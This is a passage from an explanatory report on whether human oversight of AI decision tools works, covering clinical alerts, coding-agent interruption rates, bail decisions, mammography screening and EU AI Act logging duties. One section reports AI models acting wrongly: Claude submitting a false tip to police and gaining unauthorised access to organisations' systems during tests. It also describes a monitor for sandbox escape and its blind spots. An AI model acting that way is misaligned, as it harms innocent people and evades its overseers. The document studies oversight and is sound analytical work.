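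*Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* (Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2022) used imaginary alerts to show that prompt confirmation can be associated with survival even when the alerts have no effect. The researchers took old emergency records from two health systems and used repeated coin flips to give each patient an "alert" at a random time. They then sorted the patients into two groups, partly by chance and partly by whether a blood test for lactate, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, had already come back above a certain level. In the group representing prompt confirmation, 3.3% died at one health system and 3.6% at the other, compared with 6.4% and 5.1% of the remaining patients. No doctor had seen these alerts, so they couldn't have saved anyone. The association disappeared when the researchers accounted for whether a lactate result was available.

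This shows that a comparison like the TREWS study's can suggest a benefit where none exists, but not that it did so in that study. Three of the TREWS researchers replied in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’* (Adams, Henry and Saria, 2022) that the coin-flip exercise assumed unrealistic behaviour by doctors. But their own data supported part of the criticism. Before the alert, staff had already ordered blood cultures for 70% of the patients whose alerts they confirmed promptly, compared with 51% of the others.

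The researchers then repeated their analysis, adjusting for these orders, the time of day and how busy the unit was. Mortality was still 2.7 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% interval 1.1 to 4.5), a relative reduction of about 15%. Both sides had commercial ties. Two of the critics had co-founded a start-up, and one of the TREWS researchers was affiliated with Bayesian Health.

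The TREWS result held up under a serious challenge, but it is still an association. Statistical adjustment can account for the tests a doctor ordered, but not for everything that worried the doctor. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly measure how suspicious a doctor was at the time of an alert. The study also compared fast and slow responses among patients who all had alerts, so it can't show what would have happened without the tool.

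Later trials provide better evidence that alerts can speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial at a Thai hospital in which an AI alert cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 50 minutes to 46. The median understates the improvement, because the share of patients still waiting after three hours fell by half, from 11% to 5.5%.

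The evidence on deaths is less consistent. In that review, the two sepsis studies that reported lower mortality, including the TREWS study, were not randomised. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, an October 2026 review, covers a different set of studies. Of those with stronger designs, one reported lower mortality with AI monitoring for sepsis, and another found no material effect on the sepsis outcomes it measured.

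The US Food and Drug Administration cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis device on 30 April 2026 because it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). This clearance does not establish that prompt confirmation saves lives.

A hospital could test the effect of speed more directly by randomly choosing half of the alerts still unanswered after an hour and calling a second doctor about those. Doctors would still get the original alert for every patient. If the extra call made responses faster and fewer patients in that half died, the hospital would have good evidence that responding sooner helped.

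The benefits agency has the same problem interpreting its own records. If the files caseworkers finish quickly contain fewer mistakes, that may be because those files were easy. The agency would have to move randomly chosen files to the front of the queue to find out whether speed itself protects claimants.

### How quickly do users stop a coding agent?

The time a user has to respond to a coding agent's action may range from seconds to most of an hour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes usage data for Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026, several months before the company made auto mode the default. It measures "turns", which last from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes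 in January 2026, when about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The percentile fell somewhat afterwards.

Another company also found a few very long runs among many short ones. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch reports that the median Claude Code session lasted one minute, while the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. A session can contain several turns, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

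If an agent makes a mistake ten seconds into a turn and the user looks only when it stops, the user finds the mistake about 35 seconds later in a median turn, but nearly 45 minutes later in a 45-minute turn. By then, the agent may have built a good deal of further work on the mistake. A long turn isn't dangerous in itself, though, and the user may be watching throughout.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom and also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic reasonably interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed, but notes that experienced users may also attempt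 harder tasks, which would require more input from them.

The rise in interruptions doesn't show that users intervene in time. If an agent deletes a database ten seconds into a turn, Anthropic's measure would count an interruption at five seconds the same as one at thirty, though only the earlier one would prevent the deletion.

Like an override rate, the interruption rate doesn't show how many of the interventions were needed. We can't tell from the published rates whether an experienced user who interrupts 90 turns in 1,000 prevents more harm than a new user who interrupts 50.

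Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that much of this activity has little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories don't separate those out. (Claude itself assigned the reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying conversations by hand.)

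Interventions can also become less frequent as an agent's work improves. Among Anthropic employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Setting a target for interruptions would therefore carry the same risk as setting one for overrides.

Interrupting an agent does not help once it has taken an irreversible action, so a person or an automated check has to block such actions beforehand. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

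An agent can give users time to intervene by stopping to ask, which lets them think for as long as they need. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and 11% of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation before acting. But pausing helps only if the agent recognises that it should stop, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

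Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, and would focus instead on whether they are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. This fits the evidence that people approve dangerous commands when they see a stream of prompts, but Anthropic also sells autonomous agents and has a commercial interest in this view. Whether people can intervene in time needs a separate test. An employer could plant harmful steps at known moments in simulated sessions and measure how often users stop them before they take effect. Some should come late in the session, when users may be paying less attention.

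### A false tip to the police

A developer can take far longer to discover an agent's mistake than any of these turns lasts. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, which the police called "unacceptable".

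Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal, and the tip ended up marked as spam. Anthropic's oversight was not responsible for that outcome, because it had not caught the tip in time. During those two months, a detective could have spent days on the false lead or questioned an innocent person. The delay includes both the time to discover the tip and the time to tell the police. Better monitoring would shorten the time to discovery, but the time to notification depends on who decides to notify the people affected and how quickly they do it.

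Anthropic had already found other incidents by reviewing past transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Such reviews can uncover harm that nobody noticed at the time and help prevent a repetition, but they happen too late to prevent the original harm.

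Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which predates the October disclosure, describes a different approach, a real-time automated check for models that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly obtain internet access. When the check flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the model can't keep acting while that person investigates. However, the check looks for particular kinds of behaviour, and might not flag a false statement on a website that the model had permission to visit.

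After the incidents it disclosed in October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Without access, a model can't send a false tip, even if its overseers react slowly. The suspension will probably make it harder to test how models behave on real websites. If Anthropic restores access, it will need to show that it can detect a false tip before the police do.

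## Does adding a human reviewer improve outcomes?

Reviewers can catch errors in time and still not improve outcomes, because they also reject correct outputs. To find out whether review helps, an organisation has to compare the AI alone, the person alone and the two together, on the same cases and by the same measure of success. Researchers often leave out results for the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published studies, found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 also reported how the AI performed by itself.

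### More than half of the overrides must be right

The benefits agency's tool makes 200 wrong recommendations a month. Suppose caseworkers deciding without it would make 400 mistakes. In March, caseworkers using the tool made 198, because they corrected 100 of its wrong recommendations but overrode 98 right ones. If the agency compared only caseworkers with and without the tool, it would find that mistakes had halved, which researchers call augmentation. But the tool alone would have made 200 mistakes, so nearly all of the improvement came from the tool rather than the review.

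Each recommendation is simply to grant or refuse, so every right override removes an error and every wrong one adds an error:

mistakes prevented by review = right overrides − wrong overrides

Review therefore improves on the tool alone only if more than half of the overrides are right. To check this, experienced staff need to decide only the 198 overridden claims again, because any errors the caseworkers missed would also have happened without review.

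The same caseworkers can go from slightly useful to harmful if the tool improves. In the earlier example where a September update halved the tool's errors, caseworkers overrode the tool correctly 50 times and wrongly 99 times. The agency made 149 mistakes that month, while the updated tool alone would have made 100.

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally serious. Suppose that 80 of the 100 errors caught in March were wrong refusals and the other 20 were wrong grants, and that all 98 mistaken overrides gave money to people who weren't entitled to it. Review then led to 80 fewer wrong refusals and 78 more wrong grants. An agency that considers a wrong refusal much worse than an overpayment could reasonably call that a success, but it should decide how much worse before it sees the results.

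The agency could measure how caseworkers perform alone by hiding the tool's recommendation from them on a random group of claims, while still recording it. About 1,100 claims in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference between a 4% and a 2% error rate. Detecting a difference of half a percentage point would take nearly 14,000 in each group.

### A judge with and without a risk score

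*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) developed a method for this three-way comparison and applied it to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm, recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. In 1,891 cases, whether the judge saw the recommendation was randomized.

The judge disagreed with the algorithm in about 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation, and in about 25% after seeing it. The recommendations therefore influenced some decisions, but didn't make them significantly more accurate overall. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. Leaving the final decision to a judge therefore probably prevented some unnecessary bail.

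The result for the algorithm alone is less certain because it never decided cases on its own. When a judge demands bail, researchers can't observe how that person would have behaved if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data, and they present their analysis of interim data as an illustration of the method. The agency has less of this problem because experienced staff can decide any claim again, whether the caseworker granted or refused it.

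The preferred option also depended on the weight given to each kind of mistake. When the concern was missed court dates, the evidence clearly favoured the judge only if an unnecessary demand for bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in the courts, concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

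### Do combinations beat the better partner?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the main early evidence on how often a person working with an AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone.

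The average includes both gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The first two rows of the table come from one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite. The third comes from a randomised trial of doctors working on written cases, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes.

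| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing written cases, with GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People who couldn't spot fake reviews had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. This is a problem for laws that require human review, because organisations are most likely to adopt a tool when it outperforms their staff.

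In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the 2024 analysis. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they trailed the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. This doesn't support the hope that the problem was fading. Earlier results had left some room for that hope, since the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes.

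The second figure is based on only 171 results, since most experiments again didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the uncertainty ranges overlap and the tasks differ, so this is weak evidence that combinations are getting worse.

Both analyses found very large differences between studies. They also measure average performance, whereas an organisation may keep a reviewer mainly to prevent rare, catastrophic errors. A reviewer who prevents one such error could be well worth having, even if they slightly lower average accuracy. The organisation would still need evidence that the reviewer prevents these errors, which it could get, for example, by planting some and checking whether the reviewer catches them.

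### Recruiters and lenders who knew the AI discriminated

Reviewers are supposed to prevent discrimination as well as errors. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether they prevent discrimination. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

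The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well at the sums or repaid more. One group of professionals chose without AI. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

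The warning didn't make the professionals more selective, and they were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed that gender bias but not the bias over nationality. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women instead.

Participants often overrode the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they overrode the discriminatory AI no more often than the fair one, so a high override rate would have falsely reassured an employer that human review was correcting the discrimination.

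Participants with AI also earned no more than those without it, even though most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time than they did from their own choices. (The AI may have had an unfair advantage, since the researchers had trained it on the same pool of applicants.) Human review failed to stop the generic AI's discrimination and lost most of the benefit of its predictions.

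The experiment was artificial because participants saw six characteristics instead of a full application, and their pay rewarded performance without penalising discrimination. A recruiter who could face a legal complaint might behave differently. But the participants worked in the relevant professions, and the researchers assigned them to groups at random, so the experiment is strong evidence that telling reviewers about a bias isn't enough to make them correct it.

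### A Danish job portal

Evidence from ordinary work is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could examine these candidates and then search for more, or skip the recommendations and search on their own.

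The study divided women's chance of being chosen by men's, so 1 means equal chances and a lower ratio means women were less likely to be chosen. The ratio would have been 0.699 if Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top candidates. It was 0.813 for recruiters who skipped the recommendations and 0.854 for those who used them.

Reviewing the AI's list accounted for only part of this. The ratio was 0.791 among the recommended candidates whom recruiters chose to contact, and 0.876 among those they found afterwards in their own searches. Unlike the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who could only choose between the candidates in front of them, the recruiters could add new ones.

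The evidence that recruiters using the AI did better than recruiters working alone is weaker than the evidence that recruiters did better than the AI. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the job's difficulty and industry. The AI's top candidates were also somewhat more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used its list (0.710) than across all vacancies. Those jobs may simply have suited a more balanced pool of candidates. The study also compares women and men across the whole database, not only among people qualified for each job.

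Jobindex doesn't know whom employers eventually hired, so the study can't show that women got more jobs or that employers got better staff. Kaya also works at Jobindex. Still, the comparison between the AI's list and the recruiters' final choices for the same vacancies suggests that human involvement can reduce a bias. The Joint Research Centre's result doesn't prove that human involvement never does.

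### What the Swedish mammography trial compared

The strongest favourable evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

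According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, so the final analysis counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

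The 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Lund University nevertheless reported fewer missed cancers in its headline. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it did, but not to measure deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI shows that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as two radiologists without it, while reading far less. However, no group had its mammograms read by the AI alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one mammography AI that, working alone, outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists in data from earlier studies. But those studies took place outside routine screening, and a good average score doesn't mean the AI and the radiologists miss the same cancers.

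The trial is consistent with the experiment in which wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists. A programme can find more cancers even when individual radiologists follow bad advice, if the advice is usually good and the AI sends the riskiest images to a second reader.

### Fewer and riskier cases

This way of allocating work is probably the best-supported change to a reviewer's job, but MASAI tested it together with the marks on the images, so the benefit of allocation alone is unknown.

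The agency's numbers show why reviewing only the risky files could help. Suppose the tool can pick out 2,000 risky files containing 120 of the 200 wrong recommendations. If caseworkers catch half of those errors and wrongly reject 1% of the correct recommendations, as in March, they correct 60 errors and introduce 19. That leaves 159 mistakes, down from 198 when they reviewed everything, because they have far fewer correct recommendations to reject by mistake. They could also spend five times as long on each file.

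The other 80 errors would take effect without anyone seeing them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) examines this risk in a simulation of the main US food-benefit programme. It compares reviewing only AI-flagged cases with a combined approach, in which staff also do ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, compared with 25 under the combined approach.

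The simulation also varied how often reviewers corrected a flagged error. When this rate was lowered from 80% to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 24 reached it with the combined approach. A better flagging tool can't make up for reviewers' failure to correct the errors in flagged files. These results depend on assumed success rates rather than data from real caseworkers, but they support keeping some ordinary reviews of unflagged claims.

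A more ambitious version gives the person and the AI different parts of the task. The agency's tool could check the arithmetic on payslips, while caseworkers decided whether two people count as a couple. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations that divided the work in some way did better when compared with either people alone or the better partner. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and the researchers call this finding exploratory. Their 2024 analysis found only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, too few to establish a benefit.

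### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another option is to have reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's. In the ScreenTrustCAD mammography study, two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional reading. The study also added the AI as a third reader, so it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the judgements independent.

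There is separate evidence that seeing an AI's advice suppresses doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without advice, but only 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to just 7%. Across several experiments, however, payment made people more likely to override wrong advice and improved their accuracy. An employer could try something similar by rewarding caseworkers for correct final decisions, including correct approvals, instead of for speed.

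Suppose the agency's caseworkers decided every claim before seeing the tool's recommendation, and a senior colleague settled the disagreements. If the caseworkers also got half of the tool's 200 errors wrong, those 100 errors would stand because the colleague would never review them. The caseworkers' other 300 mistakes and the tool's other 100 would produce 400 disagreements. If the colleague settled 90% of those correctly, 40 mistakes would remain, for a total of 140.

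This would be better than March's 198, but the caseworkers would have to do all the work the tool was meant to save. The result also depends on how often people and the tool make the same mistakes. If these mistakes were unrelated, only about eight errors would go unchallenged and the total would fall to about 66.

Deciding first might also help reviewers keep their skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of colonoscopies after they began using AI routinely. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. But if AI did cause it, an agency that measured its caseworkers' unaided performance in the first year couldn't assume the figure still held in the third.

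### Better screens and the authority to refuse

Showing reviewers more information doesn't necessarily help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. They missed small errors with large consequences when the display listed the agent's steps at length.

Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well human-AI combinations performed. The 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone. Generative AI may give more useful explanations than older systems did, but this finding is also exploratory. An agency that adds explanations should therefore test them with planted errors before relying on them.

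Much of the other guidance on interfaces is plausible, but its effect hasn't been measured. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with relevant expertise to oversee an AI that graded student tests, giving them 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers drew on the workshops and on theories of good work to propose twelve design considerations, such as making the reviewer's responsibilities clear. They didn't measure whether an interface built that way helps people catch more errors.

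Some advice concerns the authority that human overseers should have. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, recruiters may ignore the AI's evaluation and assess an applicant independently, and people who monitor the whole system can stop it. These powers are sensible, but the example doesn't measure whether they improve hiring.

Formal permission may not be enough either. After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, researchers interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends guidelines on when to override, along with training and feedback on reviewers' decisions, but the experiment didn't test any of these measures.

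Coding-agent users reject whole plans far more often than single actions. This suggests that people use their authority more readily at some points than at others, but it doesn't show that they use it well. The benefits agency could test whether more authority improves decisions by letting a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers reject recommendations without a manager's approval and guaranteeing that nobody would penalise them for a reasonable mistake. If those caseworkers made more correct overrides without a matching rise in wrong ones, the extra authority would have improved decisions.

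## Do the records let an outsider reconstruct a decision?

An outsider can reconstruct a decision if the records show the input, the model version, the output, what the reviewer saw and did, and the result. The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, but for most of these systems it doesn't list what each entry must contain. An organisation can therefore keep every log the law requires and still be unable to show an appeal officer or a court how it reached a particular decision.

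### What the AI Act requires organisations to log

Article 12 covers what a system must be able to record, and Articles 19 and 26 cover how long organisations must keep the logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that notes staff write by hand don't count, but the law doesn't prescribe a format or specific fields.

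The exception is remote biometric identification, for which the logs must show at least when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. The benefits agency's tool falls outside this rule, so Article 12 doesn't expressly require a record of which caseworker reviewed a claim. It requires only a level of "traceability" appropriate to the tool's purpose, and *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the Act does not define the term.

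Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so they may not cover logs that a vendor holds. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override both duties. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

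*Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that logging and oversight are separate duties, although both apply from the same dates. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging rule without showing that effective oversight was possible. One example is an automatic log entry that reads only "claim 4417, refuse, approved, 10:42".

### A logging standard still in draft

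Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The main international standard on logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a final draft in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The *Artificial intelligence* page of DIN, the German standards body, lists the German edition as a project based on a final European draft. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives 14 June 2027 as the European publication date. That would leave vendors of stand-alone high-risk systems less than six months before their duties begin on 2 December 2027.

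*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, goes through an earlier draft clause by clause. Under that draft, systems would log events during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The entries would include timestamps, errors and how the system handled them, and user IDs "where privacy permits". An annex offers a sample data structure, but the draft doesn't require a fixed one.

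A vendor that read the wording about interventions narrowly might log every rejection in detail but record almost nothing about approvals, the decisions that contain the missed errors.

A European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to connect this technical work to the AI Act. Once it is final and officially recognised, the law will presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies' draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), dates from May 2026, and public comments closed on 20 August. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* calls the arrangement circular because the Act leaves the details to the standard, while the official request for the standard refers its drafters back to Article 12 of the Act. The drafters can still be more specific than the request, and VDE reports that the draft covers the events deployers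 need for monitoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, cites late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

### One refusal, from payslip to appeal

The benefits agency has to decide what to record before the standard is available. Suppose a cleaner with two part-time jobs applies for a benefit. Her payslips show €900 and €600 a month, a total of €1,500, which is below the income limit of €1,800. The tool counts the second payslip twice, arrives at €2,100 and recommends refusal. A caseworker approves the refusal, and an appeal officer reverses it two months later. The table lists what a full record would contain and what an outsider couldn't establish without each part.

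| Part of the record | What it shows | What would be unclear without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | An application and two payslips | Whether the tool received bad data or misread good data |
| Model version | Version 2.3 | Which other claims might contain the same mistake |
| Output | "Refuse", with an income of €2,100 | Whether the mistake began with the tool or the caseworker |
| What the caseworker saw | The recommendation and the total, with the payslips one click away | Whether the caseworker could have noticed |
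| Time spent | 70 seconds, payslips not opened | Whether there was time to check the sum |
| Action and reason | Approved, no reason required | Whether the caseworker agreed, had doubts or didn't consider it |
| Final result | Refusal letter sent on 4 March | Whether the agency carried out the caseworker's decision |
| Later correction | Reversed on 6 May, arrears paid | Whether anyone found and repaired the mistake |

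An investigator will probably find it hardest to recover what the caseworker saw, because files change. By May, the cleaner's file might include a letter from her employer confirming her wages. An investigator who opened it then would see evidence that the caseworker never had, and might judge the caseworker too harshly. To avoid this, the software has to save what it displayed on the day, or keep dated versions of the file and the screen layout so that someone can rebuild the display.

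Common checklists cover the system's role in this case better than the caseworker's. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, checks each entry for a system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags. It also checks for a link to the model version. These fields would show the €2,100 and who approved the refusal, but not what was on the screen or why the caseworker agreed.

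TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for heads of security, lists human intervention near the end, in the same item as tool calls and errors. According to *Agentic process evidence*, a security standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit, requires more when an AI system takes security-critical actions on its own initiative. The record must include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. An investigator would still not know from this record what information the approver had.

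### Would recording the interaction close the gap?

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that this omission is a general problem. Logs typically record inputs, outputs, model versions and errors. Many serious failures, however, come from confusion over who is responsible, from poor oversight or from mistakes that people and systems fail to repair together. The paper calls the missing information the "interaction-trace gap" and proposes a minimum record of six things:

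- transfers of authority between the system and people
- the system's declared role, compared with the role it played in practice
- the points at which someone exercised oversight
- attempts to repair a misunderstanding or mistake
- "grounding signals", which presumably means signs that the person and the system were working from the same understanding
- who owned the final decision

A real company's experience suggests why logs leave out the people involved. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a development team that set up Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing what AI applications do. Setup took about 32 person-hours over two working days and let the team inspect the AI's inputs and outputs and diagnose errors. But the records identify only the client organisation, not the individual who used the system. Identifying individuals would require reworking the login and logging systems,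 and might conflict with privacy. If the agency's vendor had the same setup, its log would show that "the agency" had approved the cleaner's refusal, but not which of the ten caseworkers did so.

In the cleaner's case, the proposed record would supply several missing facts: that the decision passed from the tool to a named caseworker, that a review took place on 3 March, and that an appeal officer later corrected the mistake. Comparing declared and actual roles across many claims would help show whether a supposedly advisory tool was in effect deciding them, which was the issue in the SCHUFA case. The agency would still need the ordinary system log for the payslips and the model version.

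The record would not show whether the caseworker thought about the claim. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which studied people supervising a coding agent on short programming tasks with planted defects, cautions that people may reason hard while doing little on screen, or click a lot while checking only superficially. Caseworkers who learn that the software records whether they open the payslips will also start opening them, whether or not they read them. The agency would learn more about attention by planting errors than by adding fields to the log.

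Naming an owner for each decision could also make it easier to scapegoat the caseworker. A fair record would therefore include how long the queue was that day and whether the caseworker had the power to delay the decision. IAPP likewise says deployers should hold evidence of the reviewer's decision authority, the trigger for intervening and the escalation route.

The paper also argues that logs without interaction data don't satisfy Article 12 in high-risk work involving people and AI. This seems doubtful. Article 12 expressly requires the names of human verifiers for remote biometric identification, which suggests that lawmakers didn't mean to require them everywhere. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* has a stronger argument under Article 14, because an organisation that can't reconstruct a review will struggle to prove that effective review was possible.

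The practical argument is stronger, but nobody has yet shown that the proposed record works. The paper's examples are an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot. No employee reviewed the chatbot's answer before the passenger read it, so the case offers little evidence about recording human review. A better test would be to give two groups of auditors the same 50 finished decisions, one with ordinary logs and the other with the fuller record, and count how often each group correctly identifies where a mistake arose.

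### 99% logged, 80% reconstructable

Even a well-designed record is useless for decisions it doesn't cover. Two measures show how far an organisation's records go:

logged share = real decisions with a matching log entry ÷ all real decisions

reconstructable share = real decisions whose entry has every field needed ÷ all real decisions

Suppose an auditor takes 10,000 payments from the agency's payment system and looks for a log entry recording the decision behind each one. The auditor finds entries for 9,900 payments, but 1,900 of those entries lack at least one field needed to reconstruct the decision. The log therefore covers 99% of the payments, but the auditor can reconstruct the decisions behind only 80%.

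Readers could easily miss this in a field-by-field report. If each of the 1,900 incomplete entries lacked just one of the eight parts in the table, and the gaps were spread evenly across the parts, each part would be present in nearly 98% of all entries. A manager who saw 98% for every part might not realise that the agency couldn't fully explain one payment in five.

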